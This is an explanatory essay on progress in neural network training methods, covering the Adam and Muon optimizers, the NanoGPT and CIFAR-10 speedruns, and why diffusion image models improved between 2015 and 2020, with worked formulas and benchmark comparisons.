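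m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ),  v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The step size α is usually 0.001, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the first gradient is 0.5. Then m is 0.05 and v is 0.00025. Dividing them by 0.1 and 0.001 gives corrected averages of 0.5 and 0.25, and the parameter moves by 0.001 × 0.5 / √0.25 = 0.001. Without the correction it would have moved by about 0.0032, roughly three times as far. If the second gradient is 0.1, m becomes 0.055 and v becomes 0.00025975. The divisors are now 0.19 and 0.001999, the corrected averages are 0.289 and 0.130, and the step is about 0.0008.

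A parameter whose gradients are a thousand times smaller would take the same two steps, because the factor of a thousand cancels in the division. The step also rarely exceeds α by much, so it is easier to guess a workable α in advance. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays close to zero while v does not, so the steps become small.

### What Adam took from older methods, and what it costs

AdaGrad, from 2011, already divided each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its squared past gradients. That sum keeps growing, so if the gradient stays the same size, the step after 10,000 updates is a hundred times smaller than the first. RMSProp, which Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton presented in an online course in 2012, replaced the sum with the running average that Adam uses as v, so older gradients count for less.

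Adam combines known methods and adds a small but useful bias correction. Other researchers had already combined RMSProp with momentum. Kingma and Ba write that Adam differs by averaging the raw gradients before rescaling them and by correcting the bias. They tested the correction on a small network that learns to compress and regenerate data. When β₂ was close to 1, training without the correction became unstable, especially in the first passes through the data.

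Adam's main drawback is its memory use. It stores two extra numbers per parameter, where gradient descent with momentum stores one. For a model with 7 billion parameters at four bytes each, these numbers take 56 gigabytes, twice as much as the model. The update itself takes little computation. It needs about 14 operations per parameter, or 0.8 billion FLOP for a network of AlexNet's size, while computing the gradient for one of AlexNet's batches of 128 images takes about 550 billion.

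### Adam against plain gradient descent

Kingma and Ba compared Adam to gradient descent with momentum on several tasks, tuning the settings of every method on a dense grid. The gain varied by task. On film reviews represented as lists of 10,000 word indicators, nearly all of them zero, Adam matched AdaGrad, and both did far better than gradient descent. Adam and gradient descent did about equally well on handwritten digits with a simple linear model. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, Adam brought only "marginal improvement".

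For some years image researchers mostly kept to gradient descent with momentum, which tended to give better accuracy on new photographs than Adam did. Transformer language models, however, seemed to need Adam from the start, and some researchers reported being unable to train them with gradient descent at all. One explanation is that most words are rare, so their weights seldom receive a useful gradient. Gradient descent learns these weights slowly, while Adam takes larger steps on them.

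Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, studied when gradient descent works for language models. They trained a 160-million-parameter Transformer on 1.3 billion tokens of text, using either Adam or gradient descent with momentum. They tried batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 passages and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. Adam did about equally well at every batch size. Gradient descent matched it at 64 and fell further behind as the batches grew. In longer runs with small batches, gradient descent did better than Adam. It also beat Adam on a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 850,000 steps on batches of 16 passages.

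With the number of tokens fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps, and gradient descent needed many steps. When Srećković and colleagues fixed the number of steps instead, gradient descent kept improving with longer training and could eventually catch up with Adam. Their results also count against an older theory that Adam does better because it handles noisy gradients better, since small batches give noisier gradients but the gap between the two methods was smallest there. None of the existing explanations, including the one about rare words, accounts directly for that.

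Adam is still needed despite these experiments, because large batches allow many chips to share the work. The 1-billion-parameter run took five days on a single GPU and covered about 14 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, or about a million steps. With batches as small as those in the experiment, the same training would have needed nearly a billion steps, run one after another. Adam's compute-equivalent gain over well-tuned gradient descent can thus be close to 1 on one GPU, but Adam is far more practical on thousands of GPUs.

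The industry group MLCommons set up a benchmark, AlgoPerf, to measure how much later optimizers have added. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced it, argues that progress had stalled because there was no convincing way to compare methods. AlgoPerf fixes the hardware, the networks and the data, and measures how long each training algorithm takes to reach a set target. Entrants may change the optimizer and its settings.

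Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the first competition, which had 18 entries from ten teams on eight tasks, including image recognition, speech and translation. Each entry had five attempts to find good settings for each task. The baseline was NAdamW, a refined version of Adam. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, treats a layer's weights as a matrix rather than as separate numbers, and trained about 28% faster than the baseline on average. In a second contest, which gave no credit for tuning in parallel, the winner was about 8% faster than its baseline. No ranked entry used plain gradient descent, so the results do not measure how much Adam itself improved on it, but they put the speedup from ten years of further work at well under a factor of two.

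Results also varied widely around the average. Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the best. No entry reached the target on all eight. An optimizer's gain on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gain on another.

### Muon

Adam, like gradient descent, adjusts each weight separately, although the weights of a layer form a matrix. In Transformers, the matrix of proposed changes tends to have a few strong directions, which dominate each update, and many weak ones. Muon makes them all about equally strong. It keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix. M can be written as USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths of the directions, and Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which has the same directions with every strength set to 1.

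Computing U and V exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. In the version that *Muon* (2025), a comparison on Transformer models, describes, the program rescales M to a standard size, calls it X, and repeats the following formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 XXᵀX + 2.0315 XXᵀXXᵀX

Each round changes a direction's strength from s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, a strength of 0.9 becomes about 0.68 and a strength of 0.05 becomes about 0.76, so two directions that began 18-fold apart end up with similar strengths.

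Muon adds little arithmetic if the batch is large. Five rounds on an n × n matrix take about 30n³ FLOP, and the gradient takes about 6n² per token, so for a batch of B tokens Muon adds a fraction of about 5n/B. For Llama 3 405B, which has matrices about 16,000 numbers wide and batches of 16 million tokens, this comes to 0.5%. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival method, cites the same figure but points out that existing programs repeat some of this work on several GPUs, so the true overhead is higher.

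Muon needs less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two. It suits only the large matrices inside the network. Embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), the output layer and the normalization parameters are usually still trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

Jordan and colleagues developed Muon on small models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, adapted it to large ones in 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added AdamW's weight shrinking and adjusted the size of the updates separately for each parameter matrix. Moonshot trained models of several sizes with both optimizers, fitted a curve of loss against compute for each, and found that Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. It then used Muon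 to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In a mixture of experts, each input uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so only about 3 billion of Moonlight's parameters are active for any one token.

Later comparisons disagree about the size of the gain. *Muon* reports that the optimizer reached any given loss with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP, and that the saving was slightly larger in bigger models. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed only 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW for the same loss, a gain of about 1.1 to 1.2 times, which held steady or grew as batches got larger. The studies differ in their models, batch sizes and tuning, any of which could explain the difference. Small differences in loss also become large differences in compute late in training, when the loss falls very slowly. In *Muon*, a saving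 of about half the compute corresponded to a final loss only 2–4% lower.

The gain has been enough for several developers of large models to adopt Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Moonshot for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V4. Kimi K2 needed a modified version that caps attention scores, because otherwise the loss could suddenly jump. An optimizer that trains models faster from scratch may not be faster at fine-tuning them. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) timed fine-tuning and found Muon up to 1.2 times slower per run than Adam when both used the same hardware setup.

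### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon first drew attention in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that lets entrants change nearly everything except the task. They use one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a language model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%, on a geometric average. The smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, performs at the same level.

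The project's list of records, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms mirrors, starts on 28 May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. The first run used a training program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. By 28 October 2026, when Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, published the latest record, the time was down to 6.7 seconds, which is about 400 times faster. The largest steps were these:

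| Change | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, better encoding of word positions | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.4 |
| Muon | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.3 |
| New activation function, extra normalization in attention, other design changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.5 |
| Attention over much longer stretches of text | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 1.4 |
| More than seventy small changes from January 2025 | 214 s | 67.6 s | 3.2 |
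| One bundle, including a new optimizer, 8-bit arithmetic and a table of word sequences | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.7 |
| Hints from a much larger body of text | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 6.0 |

Until the last two entries, no record since the start of 2025 had cut the time by more than about 8%. The progress came from many smaller gains, and some of those came from engineering rather than ideas about learning. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* splits one stretch of the contest into changes to the model or its training, which saved roughly 19 seconds, and engineering, such as faster attention code and loading data in the background, which saved about 9. Some of the engineering depends on the machine. Many entries replaced 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, which Nvidia's H100 supports but its earlier GPUs do not. Others rewrote the code that runs on the chip. These changes save time on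 this machine but leave the FLOP count much the same.

The latest record makes it harder to say what counts as the same data. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been almost idle during training, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often come next. The model receives these as hints and learns how much to rely on them. This works because web text is repetitive. The test passages include lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, which occur between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, the loss is between 3.4 and 4.6 for a model without hints and between 0.03 and 0.19 for the record model. But most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

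Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in 2009 that simple methods with more data win, and they defended the method of counting what follows short sequences of words. Their argument applies here, because the largest improvement in the contest came from consulting far more text than the network had time to train on. But every contestant had the same text and the same idle processors for more than two years, so only the idea of using them was missing. The record measures only the loss on text that resembles the lookup table. It does not show that the model reasons or follows instructions any better than its predecessors.

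### Images on a fixed budget

Jordan ran similar contests on CIFAR-10. In 2024 he published a program that trains a network to 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a GPU released in 2020. Muon later cut the time to 2.6 seconds. The 110-layer residual network of 2015 had reached about 93.6% on the same 50,000 training images with roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An A100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ half-precision FLOP in 3.29 seconds, so the newer method needs less than a tenth of the arithmetic for slightly better accuracy. Part of the difference comes from different aims, since Kaiming He's group designed the 2015 network to maximize accuracy, not to reach 94% with the least computation.

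One of Jordan's tricks is a small change to how image classifiers train on mirrored copies of photographs. Training programs commonly choose at random whether to flip each image on each pass through the data, so the network often gets the same version twice in a row. Jordan's program flips each image on every other pass instead, so any two consecutive passes include both versions. The change adds no computation and improved results wherever flipping helped at all.

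The best-known measurement of this kind is Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study, which took AlexNet's final accuracy on ImageNet as a fixed target and counted the FLOP that later networks needed to reach it. GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, needed about a quarter of AlexNet's compute. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet, a saving four times the gain from Moore's law over the same years. It used about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about three hours at the speed of the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet. Overall, the required compute halved about every 16 months. The study found faster progress in machine translation, where a Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network three years later with 61 times less compute.

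These ratios describe a level of performance that the field had passed long before. They cannot show how much improved methods contributed to reaching 2019 accuracy, which AlexNet could not have reached with any amount of training. They also measure FLOP, not time. EfficientNet saves much of its arithmetic by filtering each channel of the image separately, which GPUs do relatively slowly.

### Rerunning a network from 1989

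Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets* (2022) applied modern methods to an old problem. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had about 1,000 units and fewer than 10,000 parameters, and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The original images were no longer available, so Karpathy drew the same numbers of training and test images from MNIST and shrank them to the same size. His reconstruction trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% in the original paper.

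He then added methods that were unknown or little used in 1989, one after another:

| Method, added to those above it | Test error |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the 1989 network | 4.1% |
| Modern loss function for classification | 4.4% |
| AdamW with a falling learning rate | 3.6% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.2% |
| Dropout, and the non-linear function that AlexNet used | 1.6% |

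Together the changes cut the errors by about 60% without new images or a larger network. The modern loss function on its own increased the errors, because the network fitted its training images perfectly but made more mistakes on new ones. Most of the gain came from the changes in the last two rows, which counter this memorising. When Karpathy added AdamW, it removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. However, the final version went through the training images 80 times instead of 23, which would have taken more than ten days on LeCun's workstation.

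After that, other refinements at the same network size helped little. Training the improved network on about seven times as many images lowered the error to roughly 1.2%, the best result. The same increase in data lowered the error of the unimproved 1989 method only from 4.1% to about 3%. Karpathy expected that further progress would require a larger network, and so more compute both to train it and to read each digit. The experiment supports both sides of the dispute over inputs. On this task, better methods lowered the error more than a sevenfold increase in data did, but the amount of data and the size of the network limited how much those methods could gain.

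### What small benchmarks can hide

Everyone in a speedrun works on one small task, many of them for years. They keep only the changes that lower the time, so some of what survives may suit only this model size, this text and this target. Many recorded gains are also close to the precision of the measurement. When the organisers of the NanoGPT contest changed how they timed runs, the existing record rose from 176 to 179.8 seconds, a larger change than most single records have achieved. Measurement also affects a separate track, where contestants may improve only the optimizer and the score is the number of training steps. The leaderboard lists the baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under a stricter check by Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run AI agents on the contest. The lowest claim in that track, 2,600 steps, improves on the baseline by a factor of about 1.25.

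A method can also matter at large scale and not at small scale, so judging by the speedrun alone can lead researchers to discard useful methods. One record in Brunborg's list added a form of hyper-connections, a method that uses parallel streams and that DeepSeek adopted in its main models. It saved less than 1% of the time, and four records later a contestant replaced it with something simpler and faster.

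AlgoPerf's designers tried to limit such overfitting. Each entry had to train not only the public tasks but also altered versions that its submitters had not seen, with a different activation function or normalization layer, for example. If it failed on an altered version, its score on the matching public task did not count. This precaution takes a lot of computing time. Scoring the first competition took about 49,000 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, even though the models were far smaller than a commercial language model.

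Some speedrun methods also work outside the speedrun. Karpathy merged many of them into nanochat, a program for training a complete small chatbot. In January 2026, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, he reported that nanochat could beat the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training, which cost about $73. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI around $43,000 in 2019. The 600-fold fall comes from newer and cheaper hardware as well as better methods, so it isn't comparable to the speedrun's ratios, which hold the machine constant. The nanochat model is also still small by current standards. Muon is the clearest case of a method that went from a three-second image benchmark and a 124-million-parameter language model to some of the largest training runs.

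### Adam and Muon on other machines and at other scales

Competing researchers could have run both Adam and Muon on the hardware and data they already had. Kingma and Ba demonstrated Adam with small networks on public datasets of digits, photographs and film reviews, and its only special requirement is memory. In the contest that tested Muon, all contestants used the same type of rented machine and the same text, and Muon uses less memory than the method it replaces.

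Adam could also have run on much older machines. In 1989, LeCun's group updated its network's parameters after every image, which is the worst case for an optimizer with extra arithmetic, because there is no large batch to spread that arithmetic over. The gradient for one image took roughly 380,000 FLOP, and an Adam update of the network's fewer than 10,000 parameters would have added about 140,000, lengthening the three days of training to about four. The mathematics was no obstacle either, since it is simple averaging. But there was little need for Adam before networks had parts as dissimilar as a Transformer's embeddings and attention layers, or batches large enough for gradient descent to fall behind Adam.

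Muon depends more on the hardware of its time. Its overhead is about 5n/B, where n is the number of rows in a matrix and B is the number of tokens in a batch, so it is small only when B is much larger than n. With 16,000 rows and a batch of 16,000 tokens, training with Muon would take about six times as much compute. Any GPU that can multiply matrices can run Muon, so a laboratory could have used it on small networks a decade earlier. In large models, it is worth using only with the very large batches that thousands of chips make practical.

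Residual connections helped more as networks got deeper, but the gains from Adam and Muon do not clearly grow with the scale of training. In experiments that varied the size of the training run, Adam's gain over plain gradient descent did not grow with run size, although it does grow with batch size. Muon's gain is about the same in small and large models, or slightly higher in large ones, in published comparisons that go up to about 4 billion parameters. A constant factor between 1.1 and 2 is modest next to budgets that rise fourfold a year, but it applies to the most expensive runs as well as the cheapest.

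## Why did diffusion models take five years to work well?

Diffusion turns an ordinary network into a generator of new images by training it to remove noise. It changes the task a network is trained on, whereas optimizers, normalization and shortcuts make a network better at a given task. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, March 2015) introduced the method and tested it on small images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, June 2020) matched the best image generators of the day on one standard test. Both groups trained on CIFAR-10, so new data cannot explain the improvement on that dataset.

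### Adding noise and taking it away

The method starts by ruining images in a controlled way. In the 2020 version, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and each of 1,000 steps shrinks the image slightly and adds a little random noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · z

The term z is a fresh random number for every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The term β_t sets the amount of noise and rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Shrinking the pixel values keeps them from growing as noise accumulates.

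Nobody has to run these steps one after another. If ᾱ_t is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t), a single formula jumps from the original image x₀ to any step:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

One random number per pixel, ε, now represents all the noise added so far. By step 1,000, ᾱ is about 0.00004, so almost nothing of the image remains.

To train the network, the program picks an image, a step and some noise at random, mixes them by this formula, and gives the network the noisy image and the step number. The network has to guess the noise, and the loss is the squared error of its guess:

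L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

If a pixel's original value is 0.6 and the noise ε is −0.5, its noisy value at step 207, where ᾱ is about 0.64, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.18. If the network guesses that ε is −0.3, the pixel adds 0.04 to the loss. The guess implies an original value of (0.18 + 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.45, which is too dark but closer to the original than the noisy value is.

Generating an image runs the process backwards from pure noise. At each step the program subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise:

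x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z

In the example, this moves the pixel only from 0.18 to about 0.182 before the fresh noise is added. The steps have to be small because the 2015 paper relies on the mathematical fact that when a step adds very little noise, its reversal also follows a bell curve. The network then needs to supply only the centre of that curve, and perhaps its width. The reversal of a large step can have a much more complicated shape. Because the steps are so small, the network has to run 1,000 times to make one picture.

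### Three papers on the same photographs

Networks that clean up corrupted images are older than diffusion models. *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023) explains that these networks, called denoising autoencoders, usually learned to handle one strength of noise, while a diffusion model has to handle every strength and receives the noise level as an extra input. Sohl-Dickstein's group, at Stanford and Berkeley, took the idea of gradual noising from statistical physics. They tested the method on the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, photographs of bark, and artificial images of overlapping circles known as "dead leaves". For most of these datasets they used 1,000 steps, the number Ho's group later used.

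"Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics", the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, evaluated them by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to images it has not seen. Higher scores are better. On the dead leaves images, diffusion scored 1.489 bits per pixel, against 1.244 for the previous best method. On handwritten digits it scored 317 bits, against 325 for an early adversarial network. Diffusion was therefore not obviously behind in 2015. The paper gives no measure of how good the images look, and FID, the measure researchers now use, dates from 2017.

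Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of features that an image classifier computes for real and generated images. Unrealistic images and a lack of variety both raise FID, so lower is better. The older Inception score, for which higher is better, rewards images that a classifier labels confidently.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, came to nearly the same method from a different starting point. Their network estimates the "score", the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. They trained it on ten strengths of noise and generated images by taking 100 small steps at each strength, from the strongest to the weakest. With only the weakest noise, the method failed to produce reasonable images because the network had not learned to estimate the score far from real photographs. On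 CIFAR-10 they reached an Inception score of 8.87, a record for models that do not use category labels, but their FID of 25.32 was worse than the 21.7 of SNGAN, an adversarial network.

Ho's group at Berkeley then reached an Inception score of 9.46 and an FID of 3.17. That FID compares the generated images with the training photographs, as is customary. The FID against the test photographs was 5.24.

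| | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID on CIFAR-10 | not measured | 25.32 | 3.17 |
| Other image datasets | MNIST, bark, dead leaves | MNIST, CelebA faces | CelebA-HQ faces, LSUN bedrooms, churches and cats |
| Network | convolutions at several scales, plus fully connected layers | U-Net type with residual blocks and normalization | U-Net with residual blocks, normalization and attention; 35.7 million parameters |
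| Hardware for CIFAR-10 | not stated | two Titan XP GPUs | one Google TPU v3-8, similar to eight V100 GPUs |
| Images processed in training | about 85 million | about 26 million | about 102 million |

A U-Net shrinks an image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The 2015 figure in the last row comes from the reference code that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues released. The published CIFAR-10 samples from that code were generated after 1,700 passes through the data.

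### What changed between 2015 and 2020

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues kept the network the same and varied what it predicts, how the loss weights the steps, and whether the variance of each reverse step is learned or fixed.

| Network predicts | Loss | Width of each step | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre of the reverse step | likelihood bound | learned | 23.69 |
| centre of the reverse step | likelihood bound | fixed | 13.22 |
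| centre of the reverse step | unweighted | fixed | unstable |
| noise | likelihood bound | learned | unstable |
| noise | likelihood bound | fixed | 13.51 |
| noise | unweighted | fixed | 3.17 |

Predicting the noise barely changed the FID by itself (13.51, against 13.22 with the older prediction target), and the unweighted loss did not work with the older target. Together, the two changes cut the FID by three quarters. Neither requires extra compute, and both take only a few lines of code.

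The likelihood bound, the loss used in 2015, is mathematically derived, but it gives enormous weight to the steps with the least noise. In the 2020 noise schedule, step 2 counts more than 40 times as much as step 207. Training therefore concentrates on details too small to see. Ho's group calculated that more than half of the information their best model needs to describe an image exactly concerns imperceptible detail. Their models trained on the bound had better likelihoods than that model but produced worse images. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021) confirmed the conflict on another dataset. Sohl-Dickstein's group had optimized the likelihood they measured, which was a poor guide to how images look.

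The top row of the ablation is the closest to the 2015 recipe running on the 2020 network, though the 2015 group also let training choose the noise schedule. Its FID of 23.69 is about the same as Song and Ermon's in 2019. They multiplied the loss at each noise level by the square of the noise strength, which makes it equivalent to predicting the noise with equal weight at every level. Their loss was therefore already nearly the one that worked in 2020, but their network was older and their sampling procedure cruder.

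A third experiment combines the two. *Adversarial score matching and improved sampling for image generation* (2020) trained a score model in Song and Ermon's style with Ho's network and reached an FID of 3.65 after 300,000 training steps, against Ho's 800,000. It also improved the sampling, so the network doesn't explain the whole result. Still, a good loss on the earlier network gave an FID of about 25, something like the old loss on a good network gave about 24, and the two together gave between 3 and 4. Because neither change works well without the other, the improvement can't sensibly be split into a percentage for each.

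Later work suggests that the network's design mattered too. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) kept the training objectives of the two earlier methods but changed the architecture, lowering the FID to 2.78 for the model in Ho's style and 2.45 for the one in Song and Ermon's.

Sohl-Dickstein's group could not have used most of this network in March 2015. Batch normalization had been published only a few weeks earlier, and the residual network came nine months later. Self-attention, which Ho's group placed in the middle of the U-Net, became popular with the Transformer in 2017, and group normalization, which they used throughout, appeared in 2018. Diffusion models took five years to work well partly because they needed these techniques, which all came from researchers working on classification and translation.

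The contribution of compute is harder to isolate. The number of training images hardly changed between the 2015 code and the 2020 paper, but the 2020 network did more arithmetic on each image, and none of the ablations varies the compute. The papers also don't report training the 2015 network with the 2020 loss, an experiment that would show how much a better objective alone could have helped.

### Against adversarial networks

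In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks are trained against each other: a generator produces images, and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator makes an image in a single pass, but training can be unstable, and the generator may leave out whole kinds of image as long as those it produces are convincing.

On CIFAR-10 without labels, the best GAN in Ho's comparison, a version of StyleGAN2, had an FID of 3.26, practically a tie with diffusion's 3.17. Diffusion was behind on 256 × 256 images, where Ho's group scored 7.89 on photographs of churches and StyleGAN2 scored 3.86. Based on its step count and training speed, their church model took about 50 V100-days to train (a V100-day is one V100 GPU running for a day). *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) lists 64 V100-days for the StyleGAN2 model with that score. So in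 2020, the GAN was clearly better on this dataset at roughly equal training compute.

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) of OpenAI reported diffusion models that made better images than GANs. They suspected that GANs had led partly because researchers had spent years refining their architectures, and partly because GANs can give up variety for realism. So they improved the diffusion network's architecture, mostly by using more attention and residual blocks borrowed from a GAN. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, the combined changes lowered the FID at 700,000 training steps from 15.33 to 12.19.

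They also introduced classifier guidance, which provides the missing trade-off. A separate classifier, trained on noisy images, estimates the probability p(y | x_t) that a half-finished picture belongs to the wanted category y. Each sampling step then shifts its centre by

s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

where Σ is the variance of the step and s is an adjustable strength. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, guidance at s = 1 cut the FID of a model that already used the labels from 10.94 to 4.59. At s = 10 it rose again to 9.11, because the pictures became too alike. BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN, scored 6.95, so without guidance diffusion would still have lost. Even with guidance the diffusion model was more varied: it covered 52% of the real images by the usual estimate, and BigGAN-deep covered 28%. Both models learned from the same labelled photographs.

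These scores don't measure how much computation it takes to generate an image. In 2020, Ho's machine took 17 seconds to generate 256 small images and 300 seconds to generate 128 large ones, or about 2.3 seconds per large image. In the 10.6 hours it took to train the CIFAR-10 model, the same machine could have generated only about 575,000 small images. A GAN of similar size would need roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic per image. Nichol and Dhariwal cut the number of passes about tenfold by learning the width of each step, using a loss that adds a little of the likelihood bound to the unweighted loss. With 25 steps, the guided model had an FID of 5.44 on ImageNet, still better than BigGAN-deep, but each step also ran the classifier. Someone who wanted to generate billions of images from one trained model would have good reason to prefer the GAN.

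### Captions from the web

The input-driven account works much better for the ability that made diffusion models famous, generating images from text descriptions. A network trained only with the category labels of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet can't learn what "an astronaut riding a horse" looks like, however much the loss is improved. Learning that required a very large number of captioned images, which were available only on the web.

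OpenAI trained its first DALL·E, announced in January 2021, on 250 million image–text pairs from the internet. In 2022 the volunteer group LAION released a public collection of 5.85 billion such pairs, more than 4,000 times as many pictures as the ImageNet contest provides. The developers of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open diffusion model, trained it on subsets of that collection. They report using 150,000 A100 GPU-hours, about fifty times what the latent diffusion group needed for its ImageNet model.

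Diffusion did much to improve the quality of pictures generated from text, but it had little to do with whether a program could draw from text at all. The first DALL·E was a Transformer that predicted an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. In 2023 researchers also trained a GAN, GigaGAN, on web-scale data to draw from captions. Transformers, GANs and diffusion models all gained this ability once the captions were available, which fits Jack Morris's view that breakthroughs come from new sources of data.

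### Making diffusion cheaper

While budgets grew, other researchers reduced the computation needed. Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, first trains a separate network to compress and restore pictures, then runs diffusion on the compressed version. Reducing each side of a 256 × 256 picture by a factor of four leaves 64 × 64 positions, a sixteenth as many. According to the latent diffusion paper, the method reached an FID of 3.60 on ImageNet after 271 V100-days of training, better than the 4.59 of Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model, and needed significantly less compute. Generating pictures was still slow, at 0.4 a second on an A100.

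Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia showed in 2022 how much earlier diffusion models had lost through careless design choices. They separately tuned the noise schedule, the scaling of inputs and outputs, the loss weighting and the sampling procedure, which earlier papers had treated as a package. On CIFAR-10 without labels, they reached an FID of 1.97 with 35 passes through the network, while Ho's group had needed 1,000 passes to reach 3.17. They also lowered the FID of Dhariwal and Nichol's 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet model from 2.07 to 1.55 by changing only the sampling procedure, without retraining it.

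Generating an image in one step takes extra training. In progressive distillation, a "student" network learns to do in one step what its "teacher" does in two, then becomes the teacher of the next student, so ten rounds would reduce 1,024 steps to one. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, also describes consistency models, which learn to turn any noisy picture directly into the clean one, and a distillation method that made generation 100 times faster.

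One-step results have since become very good. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels in a single pass and without a teacher model. Dhariwal and Nichol's best model needed 500 passes to reach 3.94. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reached 1.11 by distilling an existing multi-step model for 40,000 training steps, then refining the result for another 20,000 against a discriminator, the judging network from GANs, which were once diffusion's rival.

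These records do not hold everything else constant. Both methods work inside a compressed space that an earlier network provides. The first also relies on a pretrained network to compare images, and the second on a whole pretrained generator, so others spent part of the compute. Extra steps can still help. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports an FID of 10.00 for one small model in a single step and 7.74 for the same model in 25. FID may also have little room left to measure improvement. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reports that the strongest released ImageNet generator still scores about 2.05 on a stricter measure, where real photographs set the floor at 1.

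### Machines, data and scale

Other researchers had access to the data and hardware used in the 2020 breakthrough. CIFAR-10 and the LSUN photographs were public, Google lent TPUs to researchers, and the model that generated images of churches used no more compute than StyleGAN2. Song and Ermon used only two graphics cards. Text-to-image systems, however, did depend on new data, since hardly anyone had hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before 2021.

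Machines from 2015 could have trained the CIFAR-10 model. Training took 10.6 hours on eight V100s, which at peak single-precision speed comes to about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, half of what Kaiming He's group could have used to train a 152-layer residual network that year. Krizhevsky's two cards from 2012 would have needed up to two months, if the model had fitted into their memory. They would then have taken up to nine seconds to generate each small image, and about five days to generate the 50,000 that an FID score requires, so testing variants would have been very slow. The larger images did depend on newer hardware, since by the same reckoning the LSUN bedroom model would have taken more than four years to train on Krizhevsky's computer.

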